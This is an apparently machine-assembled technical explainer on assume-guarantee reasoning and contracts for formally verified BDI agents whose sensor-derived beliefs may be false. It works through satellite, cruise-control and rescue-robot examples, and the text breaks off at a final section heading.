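# Assume-guarantee reasoning when a verified agent's input predicates may be false

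## What is a verified agent, and where do its beliefs come from?

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a technique in formal verification, which uses logic to prove that a program meets its specification. Engineers use it to prove, one component at a time, that each part of a system behaves correctly as long as its surroundings meet a stated assumption. One application is autonomous agents, programs that decide for themselves what to do and when. Some of these agents choose their actions by explicit symbolic rules, and engineers can prove properties of those rules, for example that a car's controller never speeds up unless it believes the gap ahead is safe. The part of an agent that such a proof covers is its *verified core*.

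A verified core does not observe its environment directly. It works from *input predicates*, yes-or-no statements such as `safe` or `asleep(resident)`, which another part of the system supplies. This *input component* may be a pressure gauge with a few lines of arithmetic behind it, a neural network that classifies camera images, or a language model. An input predicate that the core holds as true is one of the agent's *beliefs*, even if it is false. The methods engineers use to prove that the core's rules are correct cannot prove that its beliefs are true.

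### The belief-desire-intention agent

The usual design for such a core is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) traces it to the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on human practical reasoning and to the Procedural Reasoning System, which Georgeff and Lansky introduced in 1987. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) defines beliefs as the agent's "possibly incomplete, possibly incorrect" information about itself, other agents and its environment. Desires are the agent's long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing.

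A programmer writes the agent's plans in advance. Each plan has a *trigger* (an event, typically the arrival of a new belief or goal), a *guard* (what the agent must believe for the plan to apply) and a *body* (the steps to carry out). Dennis and colleagues wrote such plans for small satellites that take up formations in low Earth orbit, where a ground station has a satellite in view for only 5 to 15 minutes on each pass. Each satellite has thrusters on three axes, and each thruster has two fuel lines, so the agent can switch lines if one ruptures. One of the plans, simplified, looks like this:

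```
new belief broken(T) : believes repairable(T), does not believe aborted
    <- change_line(T)
```

The trigger comes before the colon, the guard between the colon and the arrow, and the body after the arrow. When the agent comes to believe that thruster T is broken, it switches T to the other fuel line if it believes that T is repairable and does not believe that it has already aborted the manoeuvre. The agent infers `repairable(T)`, rather than getting it from a sensor, using the rule that a thruster is repairable if it is currently running on its first line. One belief can therefore depend on another, and an error about which line is in use would carry over into the agent's belief about whether T is repairable.

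The agent runs in a loop called the reasoning cycle. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes the cycle of Gwendolen, the programming language of the satellite agents. On each pass, the agent adds new beliefs from perception, processes its messages, selects an intention and a plan for it, and executes steps from the plan's body. If `broken(x)` arrives on one pass, the agent looks for plans with that trigger, discards those whose guards fail, adopts the plan above and sends the request to switch lines. On a later pass it perceives the result, which may trigger another plan.

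Besides perception, an agent gets beliefs from what it records for itself, which *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) calls "mental notes", and from messages sent by other agents. The lead agent in the satellite formation has no sensors. It comes to believe that the formation is complete once every other agent has reported that it is in position, and each report passes on a belief of the sender.

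### What a model checker proves

Ordinary testing runs a program on selected inputs, whereas model checking searches all the behaviours of a program, or of a simplified model of it, for one that violates a stated property. Traditional model checking needs the simplified model, which may not match the code. Java PathFinder avoids this problem by running the Java program itself on a modified Java virtual machine. The virtual machine records each point where execution could have gone another way and returns to try the alternatives.

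Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) extends this tool to BDI agents. Gwendolen's interpreter runs on Java, so AJPF can check a Gwendolen program directly. If it finds a violation, it returns the offending execution as a counterexample. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, stress that AJPF checks the same code the agent will run in operation, and does so beforehand, so it adds no overhead at run time.

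AJPF checks a program against logical formulas. Three operators matter most here:

- □p, "always p": p is true at every moment of a run.
- ◇p, "eventually p": p is true at some moment of a run. The operator sets no deadline.
- **B** p, "the agent believes p": p follows from what the agent's belief base contains at that moment.

Dennis and colleagues verified a cruise-control agent, a program that tries to drive at the speed limit behind another car. They proved □(**A** accelerate → **B** safe), where **A** marks the action the agent has just taken. The formula means that at every moment, if the agent has just accelerated, it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. Without the **B**, the formula would be about the distance itself, and checking the agent program alone could not prove it.

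A calculation outside the agent sets the value of `safe`. It compares the positions, speeds and braking limits of the two cars, using a formula that Loos, Platzer and Nistor had already proved sufficient to prevent collisions. Dennis and colleagues say they assume the calculation is correct. That assumption also covers the formula's inputs, because a proved formula can still give the wrong answer if a sensor misplaces the car in front.

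The check replaces the outside world with a substitute environment. For the satellites, Dennis and colleagues went through the code of the component that feeds the agent and listed every belief it could deliver. The substitute environment delivers random combinations of those beliefs, with a new combination each time the agent acts, and AJPF explores every possible choice. The agent's rules therefore have to work for any sequence of the listed inputs, true or false. The cruise-control check even covered a driver braking and accelerating at the same time, which a malfunctioning sensor might report. The satellite check found cases that simulation and testing had missed, such as news of a broken thruster arriving after the agent had already aborted, and the programmers added plans for them.

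The proof that a satellite eventually believes it is holding its position required 33 states and 10 seconds when thruster failure was ruled out. When any of the three thrusters could break, AJPF needed 16,609 states and 79 minutes to prove a weaker property, that the agent eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken. Dennis and colleagues had to limit which inputs the environment could deliver in most of their experiments, so a reader of the result has to check the list of inputs as well as the formula. *Encoding BDI Syntax with Theories in Event-B* (Xu, Rivière and colleagues, 2026) still names this growth in the number of states, the "state space explosion", as a limit on model checking BDI agents in realistic scenarios.

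### Why designers keep the rules apart

A designer could instead model decisions and physical control together in a hybrid automaton, whose states carry equations for quantities such as speed and pressure and whose transitions carry the decisions. Dennis and colleagues object that verification must then often treat the whole system as a unit, and that it scales badly as the decisions become more complex. They add that users often want to know why a system acted as it did, and that this explanation is difficult to extract from a hybrid automaton.

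In the layered alternative, a conventional control system handles the continuous part and the agent makes the occasional large choice. On an unmanned aircraft, the autopilot flies to the chosen destination, and the agent acts only if the destination changes or something goes wrong. Pressure and speed can take infinitely many values, but Fisher and colleagues point out that the agent rarely bases a choice on a sensor's exact value. It relies on an alert, either on or off, that a value has crossed a threshold. A limited set of such alerts has finitely many combinations, which a model checker can search.

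The other reason is that explicit rules are easier to examine and verify. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) therefore recommends symbolic methods for the high-level decisions of safety-critical systems, and neural networks for tasks that are hard to describe in rules, such as image classification. It adds that the architecture can then prevent a network's failures from spreading to the behaviour of the whole system. This is persuasive when the failure is a bad proposal for action, which the core can refuse. It is less persuasive when the failure is a false input predicate. The proof depends on predicates from the parts of the system that are hardest to inspect, and the core can reject a false one only if another source covers the same fact.

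### From fuel pressure to belief

In the example of the satellite's broken thruster, an *abstraction engine* sits between the sensors and the reasoning program and turns streams of numbers into predicates. The sensors and the engine together form the input component for the verified core.

| Step | What happens | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| World | A fuel line ruptures and the output pressure of thruster x falls | None: this is the fact itself |
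| Sensor | A reading arrives with an output pressure of, say, 0.4 | Tests |
| Abstraction engine | 0.4 is below the threshold of 1, so the engine adds `broken(x)` to the shared beliefs | Tests |
| Reasoning program | The agent acquires the belief, checks the guard and requests a change of fuel line | Proof by AJPF |
| Abstraction engine | The engine sets the valves, waits, and withdraws `broken(x)` | Tests |

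Dennis and colleagues tested the system in simulation, where a "gremlin" agent inserted hardware failures, and on a physical test rig, where they could push satellites off course. But these tests covered only some of the possible situations, and the proof applies only to the reasoning program.

Suppose the gauge is faulty and reads 0.4 on a healthy line. The engine adds `broken(x)`, the agent switches lines, and every property that AJPF proved about the agent still holds. If the gauge keeps reading 0.4, the engine adds `broken(x)` again. The thruster is now on its second line, so the agent no longer infers that the thruster is repairable and can only abort the manoeuvre, even though the gauge is the satellite's only fault and every rule has fired correctly.

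The comparison with 1 is a rule in a variant of the agent's language, and a model checker could in principle cover it too. Such a check would show that the engine adds `broken(x)` whenever the reading drops below 1. It would not show that a reading below 1 means the thruster is broken, because that depends on the thrusters and gauges, not the code. The last row of the table has a similar weakness. After switching lines, the engine waits and then withdraws `broken(x)` without taking a new measurement. If the pressure is still low, the next reading restores the belief, but until then the agent proceeds as if the repair had worked.

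More recent work draws the boundary in much the same place. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, put a Gwendolen agent on a wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. The agent's only job is to stop the robot when it comes too close to an obstacle. A laser scanner measures distances, and a Java program generates the predicate `too_close` if the smallest distance falls below a threshold. AJPF verifies the agent, the Dafny program verifier covers its integration with the other software, and simulation and laboratory tests cover the full deployment. Benjumea and colleagues state that the framework does not aim to verify low-level sensor processing, the messaging software that links the components, or the safety of the whole system.

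The robot's safety requirement changed as it became precise enough to implement. At first, the robot had to keep a safe distance from obstacles. The later version requires it to stop immediately when it *detects* an obstacle within 5 centimetres, so failing to stop for an obstacle that the scanner misses does not violate the requirement. In the prototype, the safety agent uses the same laser scans as the navigation software it oversees, so a scanner fault could give both false data.

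A laser scanner measures the quantity that the predicate is about, but for a predicate like `asleep(resident)`, a threshold on one reading will seldom be enough. The designer is likely to use a learned classifier, and Luckcuck notes that recognition by such components is often inherently statistical. Language models can fill the same role. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes a design in which generative models may propose beliefs, and the surrounding agent architecture must follow explicit rules when adopting them.

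## What does an assume-guarantee proof establish?

AJPF proved that the cruise-control agent accelerates only when it believes that the gap ahead is safe. To conclude that the car accelerates only when the gap really is safe, an engineer also needs the gap to be safe whenever the agent believes `safe`. This second condition is an *assumption*, a statement that the proof takes as given. Until someone shows that it is true, the engineer has only a *conditional proof*, which shows that the car behaves correctly if the assumption holds.

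### Origins in concurrent programming

Assume-guarantee reasoning comes from research on programs that run at the same time and affect each other. In *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, Misra and Chandy (1981) considered programs that communicate only by messages, and specified each program with two assertions, an assumption and a promise. In *A Proof Technique for Rely/Guarantee Properties*, Stark (1986) explained that the promise must be true before any message has passed. After that, if the assumption has held at every earlier point in the exchange, the promise must hold up to and including the latest message, even if that message makes the assumption false.

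Jones's *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983) takes a similar approach to programs that share memory. In one example, several tasks search different parts of a list for the first item with some property, and a shared variable t holds the lowest position found so far. Each task relies on the list staying the same and on the other tasks never raising t. In return, it guarantees that it will change t only by lowering it to a position whose item has the property. Each task's guarantee implies what the others rely on, so the tasks can safely run together.

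Earlier methods proved finished components correct one by one and then checked whether the proofs interfered with each other. Jones wanted programmers to settle the assumptions first, so that they would not build on a mistaken assumption and discover it only in a final test.

In work published in 1985, Amir Pnueli wrote both the assumption and the guarantee in temporal logic, which uses the operators □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"). In *Open Systems in TLA*, Abadi and Lamport (1994) credit him as the first to do so. Temporal logic suits programs that never finish, such as an agent that keeps repeating its reasoning cycle.

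### The basic rule

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write the central statement as a triple ⟨A, M, P⟩, where A is an assumption, M a component and P a property. The triple is true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. The simplest rule combines two triples into a third:

1. ⟨A, M1, P⟩: M1 satisfies P under the assumption A.
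2. ⟨true, M2, A⟩: M2 satisfies A with no assumption.
3. Therefore ⟨true, M1 || M2, P⟩: M1 and M2, running together, satisfy P with no assumption.

To *discharge* an assumption is to show that it actually holds, and the second line does this for A.

In the cruise-control example, M1 is the agent together with the car it drives. M2 is the input component, which measures the gap and supplies `safe`. P is the property that the car never accelerates while the gap is unsafe, and A is the assumption that the agent never believes `safe` while the gap is unsafe. At any moment the system is in one of four situations:

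| Is the gap safe? | Does the agent believe `safe`? | May the agent accelerate? | A | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Holds | Holds |
| Yes | No | No | Holds | Holds |
| No | No | No | Holds | Holds |
| No | Yes | Yes | Fails | Fails if the car accelerates |

The first premise of the rule is easy to prove here, and the proof does not involve the radar. A excludes the last row, and P holds in the other three because AJPF has shown that the agent never accelerates without the belief. The second premise is entirely about M2, and to prove it an engineer must show that the last row never occurs. This requires more than an accurate radar, because the car in front may brake while the agent still holds `safe` from the previous pass of its reasoning cycle. The system is then in the last row even though every measurement was correct. The assumption therefore covers delay as well as accuracy.

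The second row also contains an error, since the agent fails to believe something that is true. A permits this error because its only effect is to keep the car slow. This makes A weaker than the assumption that `safe` is always correct, and therefore easier to discharge.

Păsăreanu and colleagues automate the search for the weakest sufficient assumption. Their example is an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a camera and a neural network. M1 is the controller and the aircraft's movement, M2 is the camera and the network, and P is the property that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. Their algorithm starts from the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway and works backwards to find the sequences of network outputs that could lead to those states. The weakest assumption excludes only those sequences. M1 combined with any component N then satisfies P exactly when N satisfies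 the assumption.

That establishes the first premise. The paper describes formally checking the second as infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely enough. Instead, it uses the assumption to monitor the network's outputs at run time.

Even a simple sensor rarely satisfies its part of the rule unconditionally. A radar may meet A only within some range of temperatures. If B stands for that condition, the engineer can prove ⟨B, M2, A⟩, and the conclusion becomes ⟨B, M1 || M2, P⟩. This replaces the assumption about `safe` with one about temperature. Engineers can repeat this step, but they eventually reach an assumption about the physical world that they can support with measurements and tests but not with a proof.

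In Jones's examples, programmers could prove the guarantees that supported each task's assumptions about the other tasks, so he could hope to avoid a final test. When M2 contains a neural network, a final test is needed again, and a failure can reveal a mistaken assumption on which all the earlier proofs depend.

### Assumptions that depend on each other

The basic rule requires M2 to satisfy A whatever M1 does. Agents often break this requirement, because their actions change what they later perceive. Suppose a robot's laser scanner is accurate only while the robot moves slowly, and the robot's agent keeps the robot slow only while the scanner's distances are accurate. The scanner and the agent then each assume what the other guarantees.

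In ordinary logic, "if the robot is slow, the scanner is accurate" and "if the scanner is accurate, the robot is slow" do not together imply that the robot is slow and the scanner is accurate, because both statements are also true when the robot is fast and the scanner is inaccurate.

The conclusion becomes valid once the guarantees refer to time. Abadi and Lamport use a stepwise form of specification: for every n, if the assumption holds for the first n states of a run, the guarantee holds for the first n + 1. (They also require the ordinary implication to hold over the whole run.) The guarantee again has to outlast the assumption by one step, as in Misra and Chandy's definition. The robot is then safe by induction:

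1. With n = 0 there are no states in which an assumption could have failed, so both guarantees must hold in the first state.
2. Suppose both guarantees have held for the first n states. Each one is the other component's assumption, so both assumptions have held for n states, and both guarantees must hold for n + 1.
3. Both guarantees therefore hold at every moment.

If any component broke its guarantee, one of them would have to be the first to do so. Its assumption would still have held at that point, so it would have violated its specification.

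A plain "if A then G" claim about a whole run does not support this argument, because it would permit the robot to speed up at step 3 if the scanner was going to fail at step 10. Abadi and Lamport point out that no real program could exploit this without predicting the failure, so the same programs meet both forms of specification. They prefer the stepwise form because it gives simpler rules for combining components. The system must have the one-step delay, though. If the robot's speed depended on the scanner's error at the same instant, and the error on the speed, both guarantees could fail together, with no first failure for the induction to exclude.

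The argument works for *safety properties*, such as "the robot is never too fast", which a run can only violate at some particular moment. It does not work for *liveness properties*, which require something to happen eventually. Abadi and Lamport show the difference with two processes. One repeatedly copies the variable d into c, the other repeatedly copies c into d, and both variables start at 0.

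- *Safety*: the first process guarantees that c is always 0, assuming that d is always 0, and the second guarantees the reverse. Run together, the processes keep both variables at 0, and both guarantees hold.
- *Liveness*: the first process also guarantees that c eventually equals 1, assuming that d eventually equals 1, and the second guarantees the reverse. Run together, the processes still copy 0 back and forth forever, and neither variable ever equals 1.

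In the second case, neither process breaks its guarantee at any particular step, because the variable could still become 1 later. The induction therefore has no first failure to rule out.

Agents can get stuck in the same way. Suppose two satellites each guarantee that they will eventually report being in position, assuming the other eventually does. If both wait for the other's report before moving, neither ever moves, yet each satisfies its specification. Stark avoids this by requiring every cycle of dependence to contain at least one condition that holds regardless of the others. Here, one satellite would have to move without waiting.

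A deadline also helps, because it turns a liveness property into a safety property. "Reports within 60 seconds" can fail only at the sixtieth second. Just before then, neither satellite has broken its guarantee, so the stepwise form requires each one to report on time, whether or not it has heard from the other. A satellite that only waits now violates its specification, and an engineer can find the fault by checking that satellite alone. Likewise, a circular argument can use the assumption that a camera notices a fallen resident within two seconds, but the assumption that it eventually notices is a poor basis for one. Abadi and Lamport therefore advise writing assumptions about the environment as safety properties, although they add that they had applied their theorem only to toy examples.

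### Contracts

A *contract* specifies an assumption, which is what a component expects of its environment, and a guarantee, which is what the environment can require of the component (Incer Romeo, 2022, *The Algebra of Contracts*). Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) developed a general mathematical model of contracts, and *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) is a book-length treatment of the theory. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin, 2021) formalises it in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

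Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, restate the 2018 definition. A behaviour is a complete record of the values that a component's variables take during a run. A contract consists of a set of variables and two sets of behaviours over them: the assumption A and the guarantee G. A component satisfies the contract if each of its behaviours is in G or outside A, which they write as

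⟦M⟧ ⊆ G ∪ Ā,

where ⟦M⟧ is the set of the component's behaviours and Ā is the set of behaviours in which the assumption fails. The environment is valid if all its behaviours are in A. A component that satisfies its contract is in *conformance* with it.

Xiao and colleagues give the example of a program that issues refunds. Its contract assumes that a policy service provides valid authorisation information and guarantees that the program pays refunds only within the authorised limit. If the service sends an invalid limit, the assumption is false, and the program satisfies the contract no matter how much it pays or to whom.

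The *saturated* form of a contract replaces the guarantee G with G ∪ Ā, which permits any behavior when the assumption A is false. The same components satisfy both forms, so saturation makes this permission explicit without changing what the contract requires. Jones's conditions likewise place no constraint on a program once the environment has violated its assumptions. Designers can add promises for that case, but they have to state them separately.

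Saturation is useful when replacing one component with another. Jones notes that a programmer may always substitute a program that relies on less or guarantees more. In contract theory, this is *refinement*. A contract (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G, with both guarantees in saturated form. Any component that satisfies the refined contract also satisfies the original, so proofs that used the original remain valid.

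For example, suppose a camera's contract assumes a lit room and guarantees that its report of `asleep(resident)` is correct. A new camera works in any room, reporting correctly in the light and reporting "unknown" in the dark. The new camera is an acceptable replacement, but it would fail a direct comparison of the guarantees because "unknown" is not a correct report of whether the resident is asleep. Saturation adds every behaviour in a dark room to the old guarantee, so the new guarantee fits inside it and the refinement holds.

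The same example shows how little the old contract guaranteed. In a dark room, the old camera could report `asleep(resident)` all night about a resident who had fallen on the floor and still fully conform to the contract. A verified core that stays quiet whenever it believes the resident is asleep would behave exactly as proved.

### Requirements about the world

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's scheme for requirements engineering divides the problem differently. A *requirement* R describes what people want to be true in the world. A *specification* S describes how the software must behave, referring only to what the software can observe and control. *Domain assumptions* K describe how the world behaves regardless of the software. The engineer has to show that R follows from K and S, written K, S ⊢ R.

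In *Safe-ROS*, the inspection robot's original rule is a requirement: keep a safe distance from obstacles. The later rule, to stop when it detects an obstacle, is much closer to a specification because the software has access to its own detections. To derive the first rule from the second, an engineer needs the domain assumptions that the scanner detects every obstacle in time and that the robot can stop in the remaining distance.

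Abadi and Lamport describe a related technique, conditional implementation, which proves that one specification implements another, given some further formula. The formula may state a law of nature, such as that time never runs backwards, or how a low-level variable corresponds to a high-level one. An input predicate depends on this kind of correspondence, such as the satellite's link between low pressure and `broken(x)`.

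Zave and Jackson's scheme uses nearly the same logic as a contract, but the two differ in when the work is finished. A component can satisfy its contract even if the assumption is false, and its developer has then done the job. In their scheme, K is a claim about the actual world, so if K is false, nobody has established the requirement. A team that reports only "the core satisfies its contract" has shown that the developer did the job, but not that the requirement the passenger relies on holds.

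### Vacuous truth

A statement of the form "if A then G" is *vacuously true* when it is true only because A is false. This can happen in several ways, some of which engineers can detect before the system runs.

Assumptions may contradict one another. Suppose the assumptions about a house's sensors include "when the power fails, `door_open` is true" and, in another engineer's file, "when the power fails, `door_open` is false", along with the assumption that the power fails at least once. No environment can satisfy all three. Under these assumptions, the core satisfies every guarantee, including "the robot never moves" and "the robot never stops". Xiao and colleagues check for this by requiring a contract to be *compatible*, meaning that at least one environment satisfies its assumptions, A. They also require it to be *consistent*, meaning that at least one component can satisfy the contract.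 The consistency check alone would miss the contradictory assumptions, because when no environment satisfies A, every component satisfies the contract.

Even with a reasonable assumption, a property may hold only because its condition never occurs. The formula □(**A** accelerate → **B** safe) is true of an agent that never accelerates. The usual check is to ask the model checker to prove the opposite of what the designer expects, here that the agent never accelerates. The attempt should fail and produce a counterexample in which the agent does accelerate, which shows that the original property constrains at least one run. This check is particularly useful when engineers have restricted the inputs to limit the number of states, as Dennis and colleagues did in most of their experiments. If the restriction excludes every input that would trigger some plan, a proof about that plan shows nothing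 about how the plan behaves.

Before computing an assumption for the taxiing aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues check that the controller keeps the aircraft on the taxiway when perception is perfect. They do this to find faults in the controller, but a successful check also shows that at least one possible input component satisfies the assumption.

None of these checks helps if A is possible and the property is meaningful but A is false where the system is running, because the formulas are the same whether or not the radar works. Finding out whether it works requires evidence about the radar, or a monitor that can detect the failure while the system runs.

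For the second option, Xiao and colleagues give each contract one of three values during a run: FAIL if the guarantee has been irreversibly broken but the assumption has not, IDLE if the assumption has been irreversibly broken, and ACTIVE otherwise. A single "satisfied" value would not distinguish runs in which the agent met its guarantee from runs in which the guarantee no longer applied. The distinction depends on the monitor observing the assumption correctly, though, and a monitor that reads the same false `safe` as the agent will keep reporting ACTIVE.

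### From a conditional proof to a probability

Input components that use learning are usually right rather than always right, so the assumption fails some of the time. A conditional proof still limits how often the guarantee can fail. The proof shows that G holds in every run in which A holds. Any run that violates G must therefore be a run that violates A. The runs that violate G are a subset of the runs that violate A, and a subset cannot be more probable than the set that contains it:

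P(not G) ≤ P(not A).

The exact probability that the guarantee fails is P(not A) × P(not G | not A), where the second factor is the probability that the guarantee fails given that the assumption has failed. The proof gives no information about the second factor, so the bound uses its largest possible value, 1. For the cruise-control agent, this factor is the probability that the car accelerates at some point while the agent wrongly believes `safe`. It could be close to 0 for a car already at the speed limit and close to 1 for a car that has just joined a motorway.

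Now suppose that a core makes one decision from ten input predicates and that each is wrong 1% of the time. The assumption is that all ten are right, so it fails if at least one is wrong. The probability of that is at most the sum of the ten separate probabilities:

P(not A) ≤ 10 × 0.01 = 0.10.

The sum counts a case with two wrong predicates twice, so it can be too high but never too low. The guarantee therefore fails in at most 10% of decisions. The calculation does not require the errors to be independent, which is fortunate, because predicates that come from the same camera or the same language model are likely to go wrong together. The relationship between the errors does affect the true value of P(not A):

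| How the errors are related | P(not A) |
|---|---|
| All ten predicates are always wrong at the same time | 1% |
| The errors are independent | 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6% |
| No two predicates are ever wrong at the same time | 10% |

The assumption fails less often when errors occur together, but if all ten predicates are wrong at once, the core cannot use one of them to catch a mistake in another.

The 10% applies to a single decision. Many guarantees, such as □ properties, cover a whole run, so the assumption has to hold at every decision. Ten decisions give 100 opportunities for error, so the sum reaches 100% and the bound becomes uninformative. If errors were independent, the assumption would fail in about 63% of runs of this length. To keep the failure probability below one in a million over 1,000 decisions using this sum, a designer would need each of the ten predicates to be wrong less than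 once in ten billion times.

A designer can lower the bound without improving the sensors by proving the guarantee under a weaker assumption. In the cruise-control example, only a false belief in `safe` is dangerous. If the input component is wrong 1% of the time but wrongly supplies `safe` only 0.1% of the time, and delays cause no further false beliefs, the bound for a single decision falls from 1% to 0.1%. Searching for a weakest assumption is therefore useful both because such an assumption is easier to discharge and because it is less likely to fail.

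All of these figures depend on knowing how often the input predicates are wrong. If P(not A) is unknown, it could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bound shows only that P(not G) is at most 1, which is true of every event even without a proof. One predicate with an unknown error rate is enough to cause this. If nine predicates are each wrong 1% of the time and the tenth's error rate is unknown, the sum of the error rates is 9% plus an unknown amount, so the bound on P(not G) is again 1.

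An error rate from testing fills the gap only if conditions in use resemble those in the test. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that even highly accurate networks perform worse when their inputs shift away from the training data, or when someone slightly alters the inputs to mislead them. When someone is altering the inputs, the relevant error rate is the one the attacker can cause, which may be close to 100% even for a predicate that was right in 99% of the tests.

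## What has been proved about an agent whose beliefs may be false?

An engineer who does not know how often the input predicates are wrong cannot put a useful bound on how often the whole system fails. But some properties do not depend on that error rate, and Dennis and colleagues prove properties of this kind by checking only whether the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs. They then add assumptions about sensors, motors and people to derive results about the world. Their simplest example is a robot that searches rubble for a survivor, and its program is short enough to show what each assumption contributes.

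### Replacing facts with beliefs

A safety property usually has the form □¬bad ("nothing bad ever happens"). To check it, a model checker needs a model of the world as well as of the agent. Dennis and colleagues object that such a model hides many assumptions about how the world behaves, and that even its builders may not be aware of them all. They instead check □**B** ¬bad, which concerns only the agent's internal state. Similarly, they replace ◇good ("something good eventually happens") with ◇**B** good ("the agent eventually believes that something good has happened"). They acknowledge that the resulting guarantees cover the system's decisions and not its external effects.

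The aim is to show that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. This helps to answer whether an agent replacing a human operator would make the same decisions given the same sensor readings. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, since people also judge a pilot partly by what the instruments showed. But a pilot can distrust an instrument, while the agent can do so only if a programmer has written a plan for it.

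Dennis and colleagues explain □**B** ¬bad in words as the agent never believing that something bad happens. That explanation actually describes a different formula, □¬**B** bad. The two come apart when the agent has no belief on the matter:

| The agent's belief at some moment | **B** ¬bad | ¬**B** bad |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing bad is happening | True | True |
| Something bad is happening | False | False |
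| None either way | False | True |

Suppose a car's distance sensor comes unplugged and the agent receives no information about the gap ahead. The agent never believes the gap is unsafe, so it satisfies □¬**B** bad at any speed. It does not satisfy □**B** ¬bad, because it does not believe the gap is safe.

In AJPF's property language, **B** applies only to a single atomic fact, so an engineer cannot write **B** ¬bad, but can write ¬**B** bad or define a positive predicate such as `safe` and require **B** safe. The cruise-control property □(**A** accelerate → **B** safe) uses a positive predicate, so an agent that satisfies it cannot accelerate with an unplugged sensor. The property requires the belief only when the agent accelerates, which is sensible because an agent that has just started up may have no beliefs about the road.

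### The rescue robot's program

The robot searches a grid of squares after an earthquake. Its sensor supplies the input predicate `human` when the robot and a buried person are in the same square. The robot keeps track of its own position internally, and its goal is to reach a state in which it believes it can leave. Simplified, and without the plan for the first move, the program that Dennis and colleagues give looks like this:

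```
goal leave : at(S), does not believe human, square T is unchecked
    <- record empty(S), record at(T), move to T
goal leave : at(S), does not believe human, no square is unchecked
    <- record empty(S)
goal leave : at(S), believes human
    <- record found
goal leave : believes area_empty
    <- record leave
new belief found : at(S)
    <- send human(S) to the lifting robot, record leave
```

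A square is unchecked if the robot is not in it and does not believe it is empty. The robot infers `area_empty` once it believes every square is empty.

The robot records `empty(S)` because it lacks the belief `human` while it is in S; the sensor never supplies `empty`. A robot with an unplugged sensor would therefore tour the grid, record every square as empty and conclude that nobody is there.

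### What the model checker proved about it

As with the satellites, AJPF checked the program against a substitute environment, which here either supplies `human` or does not each time the robot asks for perceptions. The check therefore covers a sensor that is always right, one that is always wrong and everything in between. AJPF proved two properties on a 3×3 grid:

- The *exit property*, □(**B** leave → (**B** found ∨ **B** area_empty)): whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty.
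- The *coverage property*, (□¬**B** human) → (◇**B** at(0,0) ∧ … ∧ ◇**B** at(2,2)): if the robot never believes that it sees a human, it eventually believes, for each of the nine squares, that it is there.

The brackets in the coverage property keep □ from applying to the whole implication. If it did, a robot that had searched half the grid without a sighting would have to visit all nine squares again. Dennis and colleagues' description in words and the formula they later gave to a theorem prover both have the narrower meaning shown here.

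Checking the exit property took 52 states and 31 seconds, and checking the coverage property took 13 states and 14 seconds. On a 6×6 grid, the exit property needed only 187 states but took 14 minutes. Dennis and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the time the interpreter spends evaluating the rules for `area_empty` and `unchecked`.

Neither property refers to where the human is, so an engineer could prove both without knowing whether the sensor works or whether anyone is under the rubble.

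### From believing to finding

To prove that the robot really finds the human, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions:

- *correct_sensors*: at every moment, the robot believes `human` if and only if it is in the same square as the human.
- *correct_movement*: at every moment, the robot believes it is in a square if and only if it is in that square.
- The human is in one square of the grid and stays there.

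The conclusion is ◇found_human, where found_human means that the robot believes it sees the human and the two are in the same square.

The "if and only if" in correct_sensors joins two separate claims. *No false alarms* means that if the robot believes `human`, the human is in its square. *No misses* means that if the human is in its square, the robot believes `human`. The proof uses them in different places:

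1. Suppose the robot believes `human` at some moment. Because there are no false alarms, the human is in its square at that moment, so the robot has found the human.
2. Suppose instead that the robot never believes `human`. By the coverage property, it believes at some moment that it is in the human's square. By correct_movement, it really is there, and the human has not moved. Because there are no misses, the robot believes `human`, which contradicts the supposition. This case is therefore impossible.

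Only the impossible case relies on the model checker's result. Dennis and colleagues note that the deduction is easy to do by hand, but they also ran it through an automatic theorem prover, the Logics Workbench. The prover had no access to the robot's program. It worked with 28 yes-or-no propositions, such as "the robot is in (0,0)", and took the coverage property as a premise.

Separating the two claims also shows what remains if a sensor satisfies only one of them. With the other two assumptions in place:

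| Claim about the sensor | What follows |
|---|---|
| No misses and no false alarms | The robot finds the human |
| No misses | The robot eventually believes it sees a human, but perhaps in the wrong square |
| No false alarms | Any human the robot reports is really there, but it may search the human's square and report nothing |
| Neither | Only the exit and coverage properties |

The proof also uses only half of correct_movement, namely that if the robot believes it is in a square, it is there. The program records the new position before the robot moves. Dennis and colleagues call this order adequate for the example but dangerous in practice. Read strictly, even this half of correct_movement is false for a moment during every move, even with perfect motors, and a theorem whose assumption always fails is vacuously true. One remedy is to treat moves as instantaneous. Another is to assume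 only that whenever the robot believes it is in a square, it eventually gets there. The proof still works with this weaker assumption, because the robot still reaches the human's square and the sensor still has to report the human.

The interpreter reads the sensors once per reasoning cycle, and Dennis and colleagues point out that correct_sensors includes the assumption that the interpreter turns the readings into beliefs at suitable moments. Even with a perfect sensor, the robot could form a false belief if it records a square as empty before it reads the sensor there.

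### One miss and one false alarm

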